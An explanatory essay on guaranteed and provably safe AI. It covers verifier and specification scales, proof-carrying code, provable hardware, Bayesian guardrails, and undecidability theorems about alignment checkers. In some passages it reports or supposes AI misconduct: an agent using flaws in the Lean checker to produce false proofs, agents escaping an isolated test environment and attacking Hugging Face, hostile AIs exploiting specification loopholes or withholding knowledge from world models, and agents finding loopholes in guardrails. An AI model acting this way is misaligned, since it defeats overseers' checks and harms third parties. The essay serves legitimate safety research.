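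The scale for specifications runs from 0 to 7. At level 0 there is no specification. At level 1 a group of people judges the system by intuition, and at level 2 a black-box AI interprets a specification written in ordinary language. Level 3 consists of handwritten formal rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to state. At level 4 the specification is written in logic but relies on neural networks to connect its terms to the world. For example, "Keep two metres from pedestrians" might be a formula, with a network deciding what counts as a pedestrian. At level 5 an AI writes the specification in parts and people audit every part. Level 6 is a handwritten specification of safety in a comprehensive sense, and level 7 encodes everything people might want in every situation.

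The paper offers a starting definition of "harm", the hardest word in such a specification. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some stated default, and an alternative event would have led to a better one. Suppose a car brakes sharply to avoid a lorry and bruises its passenger. If the default is arriving unhurt, the bruise is a worse outcome. If the only alternative in the model is hitting the lorry, the braking caused no harm. If the model also includes braking more gently a second earlier, the sharp braking did cause harm. So somebody has to choose the default and the alternatives, and Dalrymple and colleagues admit that applying the definition in a complex world model would be a challenge, "to put it mildly".

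The scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10. Level 0 gives no quantitative guarantee and level 1 is ad hoc testing. Levels 2 to 5 are increasingly thorough tests, ending with automated tools that examine the AI's internal states while they search for inputs that make it fail. At level 6 the testing would cover every possible input if it ran forever, and level 7 combines this with a search directed at the most likely faults. Level 8 adds a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time. At level 9 the verifier gives an upper limit on the probability of failure that is never too low. This includes proofs that failure is impossible according to the world model. Level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read and check.

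Dalrymple and colleagues say that a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10. For the other two components, borderline cases may qualify depending on the details, though the definition excludes level 0 on both scales. The definition also accepts verifiers that offer only an "asymptotic guarantee", which are those at levels 6 and 7. A level 6 verifier would eventually find any unsafe input, but if there were none, it would go on testing forever without reporting that the system was safe.

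### People as sets of possible behaviours

Most AI systems that worry people have to deal with human beings. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both accurate and easy to understand, since an accurate one would itself be a general AI. They suggest that the world model could list a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting what a person will do. The verifier must then establish that the system is safe for every behaviour in the set.

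Suppose the self-driving car is approaching a woman on the pavement at 10 metres per second. It is 4.5 metres long, takes half a second to react, and then brakes as in the dry-road example, so it needs 15 metres to stop. She needs at least two seconds to reach the car's path. If she sets off while the car is 15 metres away or more, the car stops in time. If the car is closer, it continues at the same speed and is past her within (15 + 4.5) / 10 = 1.95 seconds, before she can reach its path. The car is therefore safe whether she stays still, walks towards the road or changes her mind halfway, and showing this doesn't require estimating how likely each of these is.

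The guarantee depends on which of the pedestrian's possible movements the set includes. If she can run, she may reach the car's path in one second, and the proof no longer applies. If she is standing at the edge of the path and might step out at any moment, no speed is safe, so the car has to stop until she leaves. A larger set makes the guarantee stronger but the car less useful.

This trade-off is much worse when the AI's output is advice, because a person who reads a message could do almost anything afterwards. If the set of reactions considered includes everything physically possible, hardly any message counts as safe. If it includes only sensible reactions, the guarantee assumes that people will react sensibly. The method replaces predicting what people will do with deciding which actions to rule out, and that is easier for pedestrians than for people reading advice.

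### Is the world too complicated to model?

Dalrymple and colleagues give several replies to the objection that no world model could be accurate enough. One is that the model can include its own uncertainty. Another is that if the model's chance of being wrong is at most ε at each step, a proof covering *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. If ε is one in a million and there are ten steps a second, this lower bound is about 96% after an hour and 42% after a day, so the second reply works much better for short periods than long ones.

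They also argue that the objection applies to every approach to AI safety. Anyone who claims that an AI is safe has some beliefs about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. If no model is good enough to ensure that an AI meets a requirement, then presumably nobody can ensure it by any method. The comparison with other methods is fair, but it doesn't make the modelling any easier.

Their most interesting reply starts from what people who fear losing control of AI usually imagine, which is an AI that devises complicated plans and carries them out reliably. Such an AI has to be able to predict the effects of its actions. Dalrymple and colleagues infer that if AI can be powerful enough to be a serious danger, then it is possible to create sufficiently accurate world models.

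The inference is weaker than it looks, because causing harm and ruling it out require different knowledge. On a dry, windy day, a person can reliably start a forest fire without knowing which trees will burn, but lighting a campfire safely requires considering every way the fire might spread. Similarly, an AI with a dangerous plan needs to predict one sequence of events, and can choose a predictable one, while a verifier has to cover everything that might follow from the actions it approves.

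The verifier can still refuse to approve the campfire on any day when it can't predict what would happen, so it needs a good model only of the actions it allows. If the inference fails, the system may therefore do very little, provided that the world model accurately represents what is uncertain.

A second difficulty is that the AI's knowledge may be in a form that people can't use. A neural network that predicts the world well but that nobody can read is only a level 1 world model. People could ask the AI to write its knowledge down, but an AI with a dangerous plan has a reason to leave out the part its plan depends on. The AI might also be the first system able to write a readable model, which would then come too late to help with that AI.

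Another objection is that reliable plans don't always need accurate predictions. A driver can reliably get to the airport by reacting to traffic without predicting it. This objection is weaker, because a verified system can react too, as the car's backup does. The argument still shows that a world in which AI could carry out long and precise plans can't be hopelessly unpredictable, but not that people will have a model they can inspect.

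### Proofs from an AI that nobody trusts

Tegmark and Omohundro, who co-wrote the paper, had already proposed a way to use a powerful AI without trusting it. Their *Provably safe systems* (2023) extends Necula's proof-carrying code from short routines to whole AI systems. People write the specification, with some help from AI. An AI then writes both the program and its proof, as the producer does in Necula's scheme, but it never writes the checker that decides whether the program may run.

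The checker can be very small. Metamath, a system for writing mathematical proofs, has a checker written in about 300 lines of Python. Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that people need to understand only the specification and the checker, not the AI, the program or the proof.

The programs would generally not be neural networks, whose workings Tegmark and Omohundro consider too messy to verify. A network would learn how to do a task, and then it, or another AI that had examined its internals, would rewrite what it had learned as ordinary code. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) calls AI writing verified code "vericoding" and conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to convert a larger share of their knowledge. Some knowledge may be hard to convert. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities to which Dalrymple,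 Russell and Tegmark contributed, note that a physicist can usually write a program to steer a rocket, but not one that recognises her mother as she does.

This scheme does not require judging the AI's mind. Alfonseca and colleagues' harm-checker had to take the AI itself as input and predict what it would do. Here the checker examines a program and a proof, and a valid proof is valid whether the AI that wrote it is helpful, indifferent or hostile. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition likewise covers verifying each output of an AI that remains completely opaque, as well as verifying an AI directly.

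The AI's intentions still matter, because many different programs can meet a specification and a hostile AI could choose the one that does the most damage. If the specification forbids deleting files but not sending them to a stranger, a program that sends them can still have a valid proof. Letting an AI help to write the specification or the world model makes this worse, because the checker can't detect a loophole that was left on purpose. People would need to audit those parts themselves, which is why the higher levels of the scales emphasise human auditing.

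### Hardware that refuses to run unproved code

A proof about a program guarantees little if the computer running it can be made to misbehave. MIRI's website gives this as a reason for doubting proofs about superintelligence. Tegmark and Omohundro would address this by proving things about the hardware too. Engineers would start with simple parts, such as sensors, memory and processors, and prove from physics that each one meets its specification and detects tampering. They would then combine these into larger systems whose proofs rely on the proofs of the parts. In an earlier talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said that "provable" should mean that the harm is impossible according to the laws of physics.

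Computer chips would then run only programs that come with a suitable proof, and other dangerous machines would have similar rules. Tegmark and Omohundro consider a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, has a laboratory make it, and spreads it with drones. Under their proposal, the design software, the chips it runs on, the laboratory's DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the plan could fail at any stage. They also suggest chips that work only in certain places, or that stop without a steady supply of digital tokens, which would let a regulator switch them off.

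They would begin with requirements that are easy to state, such as that nobody can log in to a computer without the right password. Much of the rest was still missing in 2023. Their open problems include a practical theory of provable hardware, which would have to limit the errors from treating a physical device as an idealised computer. They also concede that an attacker with enough energy can probably destroy any device, so the network would have to survive the loss of some devices.

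Kang and Kim (2026) describe flaws in Lean, a widely used proof checker. Its developers fixed one flaw that an OpenAI model had helped to find, and later three more found through adversarial testing with AI. An OpenAI agent had used one of those three to construct two false proofs of a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, including that an unsafe program is safe. Tegmark and Omohundro are right that no AI can prove a falsehood in a consistent system of mathematics, but an AI may be able to get a faulty checker to accept a false proof. This is a good reason to keep the checker small and to check important proofs with a second, independently written checker.

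In the other event, in July 2026, AI agents escaped from an isolated test environment at OpenAI through its package registry, a component with limited internet access, and about 700 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had tested the environment beforehand. Kang and Kim note that such a barrier works only if every way out passes through it. The same is true of a proof checker, and this is the strongest argument for building the check into the hardware, because the agents would then have no other computer to run on.

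### What the proposals say about undecidability

Rice's theorem and the halting problem could both apply to the formal definition in an appendix to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, although neither that paper nor *Provably safe systems* mentions them. The definition treats an AI as a policy π, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations and actions. The specification assigns a score between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model *m*, such as the probability that no harm ever occurs. The verifier is an algorithm that takes a policy and a world model and "computes or estimates" the score.

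A verifier that always stopped and returned the exact score could be used to solve the halting problem, just as a perfect harm-checker could. Like HaltHarm, a policy can simulate a program T step by step and act harmfully once T has stopped, so its score is 0 if T stops and 1 if it doesn't.

Dalrymple and colleagues let the verifier return a set of possible scores instead of one. It can return a narrow range when it has a proof, and everything from 0 to 1 when it can't narrow the score, which amounts to "don't know". A footnote also allows a verifier that never stops and keeps producing better estimates. An AI system counts as guaranteed safe only if the verifier's answer for that particular system is acceptable. They also suggest deploying an AI for a fixed period, after which it would shut down or enter a safe mode unless the verifier approved it again. This is meant to make verification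 easier, but it also removes the unlimited running time that the impossibility proof requires.

Rice's theorem applies to the code-translation example, since no procedure can decide for every program whether it does the same job as a given one. But the translator only needs a proof about the translation it has just proposed, and if it can't find one, it can propose another translation.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is the only route to safety. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem (not his incompleteness theorems). Under this theorem, a statement that is true in every mathematical structure satisfying some axioms can be proved from those axioms. Because computers have a finite number of states, Tegmark and Omohundro infer that any safety property without a proof can be violated, and that a powerful AI may well find a way to do so.

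Some programs with unlimited memory are safe even though no proof of their safety exists. When there is no proof, the completeness theorem supplies only a model in which a violation happens, and that model may contain "numbers" larger than every ordinary number. The violation can then occur at a step that no real computer ever reaches. If a program with finite memory is safe, a proof exists in principle, because the proof can go through every state the machine can reach. But that proof may be far too long for anyone to write down. In practice, engineers will usually know only that nobody has found a proof for a system, and the system may still be safe.

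Kang and Kim, who did not help write the proposal, make the missing connection to undecidability explicit. They cite guaranteed safe AI as an example of proving particular systems safe, which undecidability does not forbid, and they recommend designing systems to be verifiable. They also prove that a more intelligent AI doesn't remove the limit. If a computer program, however intelligent, proposes proofs to a checker and gives up after some number of attempts, there will always be infinitely many provable statements on which it gives up. Tegmark and Omohundro hope that AI will find the proofs. Better AI will find more of them, but its failure to find one is never enough to show that none exists.

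Song and colleagues say that formal verification gives a 100% guarantee under specified assumptions, but that current methods cannot provide strong assurances about how the most advanced AI systems will behave.

### The scope of the guarantee

| Question | Guaranteed safe AI |
|---|---|
| Which systems? | One system at a time, or each output of an AI that nobody has verified |
| Which inputs, and for how long? | Everything the world model allows, either without limit or for a fixed period |
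| How certain? | Anything from a proof to a bound on the probability of harm, relative to the world model |
| What description of the world? | An explicit world model, which can allow for sets of possible behaviours, and a written specification |
| May the checker decline? | Yes, and the system or output then goes without a certificate |

Any one of three of these answers, on the systems covered, the time allowed and the right to decline, is enough to put the proposal outside the scope of Alfonseca and colleagues' theorem, although the theorem would still apply to a verifier for all possible AI systems. Most of the remaining risk lies in the answer about the world. Kang and Kim list four things that any safety proof assumes: that the checker accepts only valid proofs, that the axioms don't contradict each other, that the formal definition of safety captures what people mean by it, and that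 the mathematical model matches the system in use. Mathematicians can work on the first two by proving the checker correct, or by proving the axioms consistent in a stronger theory. Nobody can settle the other two by proof alone, because they depend on what people want and on how the world behaves.

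## Can a guarantee be a bound on probability?

Under the definition of guaranteed safe AI, a guarantee can be either a proof that harm never happens or a bound on its probability. For many systems, a bound is the strongest guarantee anyone could honestly give. Suppose a drone has two batteries, either of which can keep it in the air, and each fails on one flight in a thousand. Nobody can prove that the drone will never fall, because both batteries might fail on the same flight. But if the failures are independent, both fail on one flight in a million.

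If the failures are not independent, the bound is wrong. Suppose a tenth of battery failures happen in extreme cold, which drains both batteries at once. Then the drone falls on about one flight in 10,000, a hundred times as often as calculated.

Bounds that come from testing have the same weakness. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. This gives about 63% confidence that its failure rate is below one in a million miles, and 95% confidence that it is below about three in a million. Both figures assume that future miles will resemble the test miles, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that other drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them.

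### Why the halting problem doesn't rule out a bound

The impossibility proof still applies if "never" is replaced with "rarely", because HaltHarm does harm with probability 1 if T stops and 0 otherwise. A procedure that could always correctly determine whether a program's probability of harm is below 1% would therefore solve the halting problem.

The proof doesn't rule out upper bounds, because a bound can be higher than the true probability and still be correct. For example, "at most 100%" is correct for every program, including HaltHarm. A checker that rejects any program whose bound exceeds the permitted risk is therefore sound but not complete, like the Linux verifier. Using probabilities also lets the checker approve systems that occasionally fail, such as the drone.

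### One error in a million steps

The lower bound of (1 − ε)^*n* that Dalrymple and colleagues give in a footnote, where ε is the world model's chance of error per step, shrinks quickly as the number of steps *n* grows. For an error rate of one in a million and ten steps a second, it is:

| Steps | Running time | Probability of safety is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 seconds | 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 90.5% |
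| 1,000,000 | 28 hours | 36.8% |
| 10,000,000 | 11.6 days | 0.005% |

The last row means that after twelve days the proof provides practically no assurance. It doesn't mean that the system will almost certainly cause harm within that time, because an error in the model might make no difference to safety.

The formula also assumes that the error rate stays below ε at every step, given that the model has been right so far. If we know only that each step, considered separately, has at most a one-in-a-million chance of error, the safe lower bound on the chance of no errors is 1 − *n*ε. This is 99.9% after a thousand steps but zero after a million.

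No fixed error rate above zero can support a guarantee for unlimited operation. To run for a year at ten steps a second with 99.9% assurance, a system would need a model that is wrong at most about three times in a trillion steps. For the same reason, Yudkowsky wanted proofs for an AI that rewrites itself a billion times.

Deploying the system for short periods and verifying it again after each one, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, doesn't solve this by itself. A thousand periods of a thousand steps add up to a million steps, and the bound is again about 37%. The pauses help only if people use them to find errors in the model or to stop the system. If the error rate fell quickly enough, the total risk could stay small forever. But Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create situations nobody has seen before, which could make the error rate rise.

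The footnote takes ε as given without explaining how to find it. One way to avoid needing ε is to consider many possible models of the world and use data to judge which are plausible.

### The most alarming theory that is still plausible

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, co-wrote both the guaranteed safe AI paper and *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024). The second paper proposes a guardrail that estimates the risk of each action an AI selects and blocks the action if the risk is too high. The guardrail starts with a list of theories about the world and gives each a weight, the probability that it is true. As data arrive, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the weights of theories that predicted the data well and lower the others.

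Suppose an AI agent asks to restart a pump in a water plant. Given the data so far, the guardrail has three theories about the pump:

| Theory | Weight | Probability that restarting causes a flood |
|---|---|---|
| The pump is sound | 0.70 | 0.001 |
| The pump is worn | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| The pump is cracked | 0.05 | 0.5 |

The obvious approach is to take the weighted average of the probabilities, which is about 2.8%. But if the pump is in fact cracked, the true risk is 50%. Bengio and colleagues instead take the highest probability of harm under any theory that is still plausible. To decide which theories are plausible, the guardrail lists them from the heaviest to the lightest. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a certain fraction, the cut-off, of the total weight of that theory and all those above it on the list. The fractions here are:

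- sound: 0.70 / 0.70 = 1
- worn: 0.25 / 0.95 ≈ 0.26
- cracked: 0.05 / 1.00 = 0.05

With a cut-off of 0.1, the guardrail ignores the theory that the pump is cracked, and the bound is 0.01. With a cut-off of 0.04, it keeps all three theories, and the bound is 0.5. If the plant's operators accept a risk of up to 2%, the higher cut-off allows the restart and the lower one blocks it. The simple average would also have blocked it, so this rule, though meant to be cautious, can be less cautious than averaging if the cut-off is too high.

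Let δ be the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. Bengio and colleagues prove that if the cut-off is below δ times the weight the true theory had before any data arrived, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk never exceeds the bound, for any action at any time. If the three theories about the pump started with equal weights, a cut-off of 0.1 gives just under 70% confidence and a cut-off of 0.04 gives just under 88%. For 99% confidence, the cut-off has to be below about 0.0033.

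The proof works because real-world data rarely count heavily against the true theory. On average, 1 divided by the true theory's weight does not increase as data arrive. A positive quantity like this has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching ten times its starting value, just as a gambler in a fair game has at most a 1 in 10 chance of multiplying his money by ten. So the true theory's weight has at most a 10% chance of ever falling to a tenth of its starting value. A low enough cut-off therefore almost always keeps the true theory on the list, and the highest risk given by any theory on the list is then at least the true risk.

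Bengio and colleagues also have a version for independent observations from the same source. It chooses the theory with the largest product of weight and probability of harm. For the pump, the products are 0.0007, 0.0025 and 0.025, so it chooses the cracked pump and the bound is 0.5. This rule needs no cut-off, but the theorem guarantees a correct bound only after enough data, and doesn't establish how much is enough. An AI's actions also affect what it observes next, so its observations are rarely independent.

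Both versions assume that the true theory is on the list with a weight above zero. Suppose that heads on a coin toss counts as harm, and the guardrail considers only two theories, that heads has a probability of 60% or of 40%. In fact the coin is fair. Bengio and colleagues prove that in cases like this, nearly all the weight keeps moving back and forth between the two theories, however much data the guardrail collects. Whenever nearly all of it is on the 40% theory, the guardrail drops the other theory and gives a bound of 40% for a harm that happens half the time.

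Adding more theories makes it more likely that the true one is on the list, but each theory then starts with less weight. If the true theory starts with a weight of one in a million, 99% confidence requires a cut-off below one in 100 million. The guardrail would drop few theories at that cut-off, and some of those it keeps will probably predict disaster from harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem, which they hope people can reduce by showing the AI examples of harmless behaviour.

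They tested the guardrails in a game with ten slot machines. An agent tries to earn as much as possible in up to 25 turns, but if a payout exceeds a certain amount, the machine explodes and the game ends. With a very low cut-off, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With a cut-off near 1, it rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. At cut-offs in between, the guardrail did about as well as the simple average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

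Bengio and colleagues also tested an idealized guardrail that was given the true theory. When it allowed a 10% risk per turn, the agent still died often, because 25 turns at that risk end in an explosion 93% of the time. The risk limit for each action therefore has to be much lower than the total risk people would accept.

A real guardrail also has to calculate the probability of harm under each theory, which brings back the problem of undecidability. If the agent asks to run HaltHarm, even a perfect theory of the physical world doesn't reveal whether T will stop. The guardrail would again have to use an upper bound, and block the action if it can't find a low one. Bengio and colleagues propose using neural networks to estimate the weights and to search for alarming theories. They ask how to stop the agent from learning to find loopholes in those estimates.

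### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes Scientist AI, a kind of AI that might run such a guardrail. It would explain data and estimate probabilities, and would have no goals in the world. Besides helping human researchers, it could calculate the probability that another AI's proposed action would cause various harms, and block the action if that probability exceeded what people are willing to accept. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched a non-profit called LawZero in June 2025 to build it, with $40 million from philanthropists.

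A guardrail is useless if the AI inside it lies about the risks. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes two restrictions on training to address this. First, developers label most text as a claim someone made, so the predictor learns to explain why people write what they do instead of imitating them. Second, they never reward the predictor for the effects of its answers. If developers scored a predictor on whether its published forecasts came true, it could do well by forecasting a bank run, because the forecast might start one. LawZero's predictor would learn only from a fixed set of data, so it would gain nothing in training from influencing events.

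They then prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor anyway:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

If we set the predictor's parameters at random many times and group the results by how well they do on the training objective, *R* is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply this fraction. For example, if at most one predictor in a trillion is dangerous in each group, and training makes dangerous predictors at most a million times more common, the probability of getting one is at most one in a million.

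Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require a predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, which is very unlikely by accident. They expect *C* to be small because training never rewards a predictor for causing harm. The theorem assumes both conclusions rather than proving them. Because *C* compares only predictors that do equally well on the training objective, the grouping answers the objection that successful training always finds extremely rare parameters. But training could still favour dangerous predictors within a group for some unintended reason, and the value of the bound depends on how strong that effect could be.

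The probability in this theorem also differs from the one in the pump example. The 2024 bound concerns the true risk of an action, while the 2026 bound concerns the training process and measures danger by the probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign after seeing the training data. These probabilities may be wrong. For the pump, an honest predictor would report the average risk of 2.8% even if the pump were cracked. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems don't settle whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant dangers. They also leave out deliberate misuse, honest mistakes and agents that use the predictor as a component, and they state requirements for labelling the text but don't provide a finished method. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's press release for the paper, describes the result as "not an absolute guarantee".

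### Numerical limits on risk

Somebody has to decide how much risk a guardrail should allow. In an interview quoted in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Russell argues that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in ten million per year, an acceptable chance of human extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that present AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which implies a current risk of about 0.1% a year. The article also reports that heads of AI companies estimate a 10% to 25% chance that AI causes a catastrophe, but it doesn't give a period for those estimates. Shortform (2025) summarises another interview in which Russell set the limit at one in 100 million per year.

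Dalrymple and colleagues propose a more general limit, a societal risk curve, which sets a maximum yearly frequency for accidents of each size. A regulator might, for example, allow a minor injury once a year but a death only once in 10,000 years. They also want developers to carry the burden of proof and to publish every assumption behind their calculations, so that regulators and the public can challenge them.

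Nobody could show compliance with Russell's limit from experience alone. To be 95% confident that the risk is below one in 100 million per year, we would need about 300 million years of operation without a disaster. Engineers could check their theory of bridges by counting collapses. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory has since reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. We could not check a limit on extinction risk this way, because nobody would be left to count the failures.

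Engineers estimate the risk of a rare disaster by breaking it down into more common failures that they can measure, as in the drone example. If two safeguards each fail once in 10,000 years and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same year about once in 100 million years. Independence is a reasonable assumption for some machinery. It is much harder to justify for AI, because a capable AI trying to get past two safeguards may look for one method that defeats both.

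The chance that the calculation itself is wrong is also likely to be far greater than 1 in 100 million. Suppose a developer proves that the risk is 1 in a billion per year according to a world model, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is seriously wrong. The true risk may be much lower, but the developer has shown only that it is below about 1 in 1,000.

The Bayesian guardrail has the same difficulty. To keep the chance that its guarantee fails below one in 100 million, the cut-off for the three pump theories would have to be below about three in a billion. Even if inspections had reduced the weight of the cracked-pump theory to one in 100 million, that theory would still be above the cut-off, so the guardrail would report a 50% risk of a flood and block the restart.

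A limit like Russell's would therefore act as a ban on powerful general-purpose AI until somebody finds a much better way to establish safety. The developer of a chess program could easily meet it by showing that the program can only output chess moves. A less demanding option is for regulators to use the number to choose which precautions to require, then check that developers have taken them. American nuclear regulators use risk thresholds this way. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, similarly argues against those who think AI risk is too uncertain to regulate, since governments have often had to regulate risks that nobody could quantify exactly.

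## Do the newer impossibility theorems reach these narrower guarantees?

The theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues rules out only a checker that judges every program correctly, and none of the proposals so far needs one. Since 2024, other researchers have published broader theorems about machines that always stop, AI systems that rewrite themselves, checkers with limited time, and systems that may answer "don't know". Restrictions like these let the proposals escape the older theorem, so the new theorems would threaten the proposals if they held under the same restrictions.

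### Alignment by design

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) treats an AI as a program that turns an input into an output. A second program, the judge, stands for human values. It reads an input and an output and returns True if the output is acceptable. An AI is aligned if the judge accepts its output for every input. The paper proves that no verifier can correctly decide, for every AI, whether it is aligned. A longer version appeared in 2025 as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*.

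The proof adapts the argument for the halting problem, using an AI that runs the verifier on its own code and then behaves in a way that makes the verdict false. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the result is Rice's theorem applied to AI.

Melo and colleagues reach a much more hopeful conclusion than Alfonseca and colleagues did. From a finite set of components proved to be aligned, and a finite set of ways to combine them that preserve alignment, engineers can build infinitely many systems that are all aligned. Melo and colleagues therefore want developers to build alignment into an AI's design instead of trying to prove it afterwards. They present their result as support for Tegmark and Omohundro.

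Their main example is a filter. The judge examines each output before release, and if it rejects one, the system releases a default output that the judge is known to accept. This works for any AI that always produces an output. A neural network that does a fixed amount of arithmetic meets this condition, but an agent that calls the network in a loop may run forever without producing an output. Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They also suggest a scoring rule under which the penalty for running longer eventually exceeds any reward. The scoring rule works only if the AI pursues the score, whereas a counter works on any program.

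Melo and colleagues claim that once a system is sure to stop, its other properties become decidable too. This needs a further condition, such as a limit on the length of the input. Take any program T and write a new program that, on input *n*, runs T for *n* steps, does harm if T has stopped by then, and otherwise prints "OK". The new program stops on every input, but it is harmless on every input if and only if T never stops, so no procedure can always decide whether programs like this are safe. Melo and colleagues' example avoids the problem because its inputs have a fixed length of L bits, which leaves 2^L inputs to try. The counter helps for the same reason, since an agent that takes a limited number of steps can read only a limited amount of input.

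They also argue that checking a finite computer requires a much larger computer, which needs a still larger one to check it, so some computer always remains unchecked. That is true of a method that goes through every state, but a proof can be far smaller than the computation it describes, as it is for ten nested REPEAT loops.

This theorem does not rule out the narrower guarantees, and the filter is itself one of them. The filter's weak point is its judge. If the AI's output is a program for someone to run, the judge, like any sound checker, has to reject some harmless code. Melo and colleagues say that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. They also warn that a guarantee about single outputs does not automatically extend to an agent that produces many of them in a loop.

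### AI systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that considering only finite machines that always stop does not solve the problem. He defines an AGI as a system that can carry out any computation and rewrite itself without restriction. He accepts that safety is decidable for any one finite machine, because a checker can go through all its states. But an AGI may turn itself into a different machine, so he thinks a guarantee has to cover all finite machines. He cites a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, which implies that no algorithm can decide in general whether such a guarantee holds.

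The proof represents a computation as a finite grid that records what each memory cell contains at each moment. For any program T, we can write a logical sentence that is true of some finite grid if and only if T stops, because a finite grid can hold the whole record only if the run ends. An algorithm that could always tell whether a sentence is true of some finite grid would therefore solve the halting problem.

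This rules out an algorithm that works for all sentences, but one proof can still settle a particular sentence for machines of every size. For example, a chess bishop that starts on a white square never reaches a black one, on a board of any size, because every diagonal step leads to a square of the same colour. Gumbau Mezquita's second point is that even a single finite system can be too large to check. His example is chess, which has about 10^44 positions, far too many to work out perfect play. But we can be sure about the bishop without examining those positions. He also notes that the difficulty applies to the worst specifications, and that others may be easy.

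His theorem about self-modification is more original. A modification rule is a procedure that takes any program and returns its next version. He assumes three things about the rule:

- If two programs behave in the same way, so do their next versions.
- A program that never produces any output counts as unsafe, and its next version is unsafe too.
- The rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.

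He proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the rule preserves its status, meaning that a safe program stays safe and an unsafe one stays unsafe. Rice's theorem applies because the first assumption implies that status preservation is a property of a program's behaviour, and the other two imply that some programs have this property and some lack it.

Gumbau Mezquita infers that when a system is known to be safe, no algorithm can determine whether its next version will be. His own example is a counterexample. In it, a program is safe if it gives an answer to every input, and the rule that produces the next version removes every answer except the one for input 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always prints "it will not stay safe" is always right about safe programs. The only undecidable question is whether a program was safe to begin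 with.

The inference does hold for some other rules. Suppose a program is safe if it always answers and never does harm, and the rule for self-modification makes the next version harmful if the present one would ever print a certain word. Predicting whether any given safe program's next version will be harmful would then require solving Turing's printing problem, which no algorithm can do in every case.

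He concludes that algorithms can certify lasting safety only for systems that have stopped changing their behaviour, which he calls narrow AI. But designers choose the rule that governs how a system modifies itself. For example, a heating controller could rewrite itself every night in any way, while a separate component that it cannot alter raises any setting below 5 degrees to 5, lowers any setting above 25 to 25, and uses 15 if no setting arrives within a second. Even if the controller never behaves the same way two days running, one short proof establishes that every version keeps the setting between 5 and 25.

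In a later discussion of practical methods, Gumbau Mezquita grants that his theorem does not apply if designers restrict the system to a small, fixed set of modifications. He regards this as sacrificing some capacity for self-improvement. It does, but the system can still modify itself, so his earlier "only" is too strong.

Designers can also allow any modification that comes with a proof of safety, as Yudkowsky suggested in 2005. If the first version is safe, and a sound checker must accept each later one before it runs, then every version is safe, however many there are. Gumbau Mezquita objects that the problem remains undecidable even with proof-carrying code, because no general guarantee covers repeated certification. But undecidability only limits which safe improvements the checker can accept, so at worst the AI stops improving.

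He also worries that an AI might already be acting as its new, unchecked version while that version is being certified. But the old version can keep working until the check finishes, just as a Linux computer keeps running while the kernel checks a new program. Löb's theorem isn't an obstacle either, as long as the checker is fixed and the AI can't alter it, because each version then needs a proof about its own behaviour and not about its successors' reasoning. The theorem becomes an obstacle again if the AI is allowed to replace the checker too.

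Finally, Gumbau Mezquita considers using one AI to supervise another. He argues that a supervisor able to check a general AI must itself be a general AI, and so needs its own supervisor, without end. He says a weaker supervisor can always be fooled, because an AI could behave well on the inputs the supervisor examines and badly on all the others. This is a fair warning about testing, but his proof covers only supervisors that watch an AI's behaviour on a limited set of inputs. A checker that reads a program can cover infinitely many inputs at once. For example, if a program doubles whatever whole number it receives, the checker can establish from one line of code that it always prints an even number. A small proof checker, like the one Tegmark and Omohundro propose, can also supervise an AI much more capable than itself.

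### A checker that can read the parameters

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) also confuses watching a system with reading it. She argues that no checker can be sound, complete and tractable at once, though she accepts that it can have any two of these qualities. A checker is tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of the system's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how the system behaves.

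She gives two reasons. The "semantic barrier" is that a sound and complete checker can't be tractable. For programs in general this follows from Rice's theorem, and for neural networks from a result about how hard they are to verify. The "statistical barrier" is that a sound and tractable checker can't be complete, because it has time to try only a limited number of inputs.

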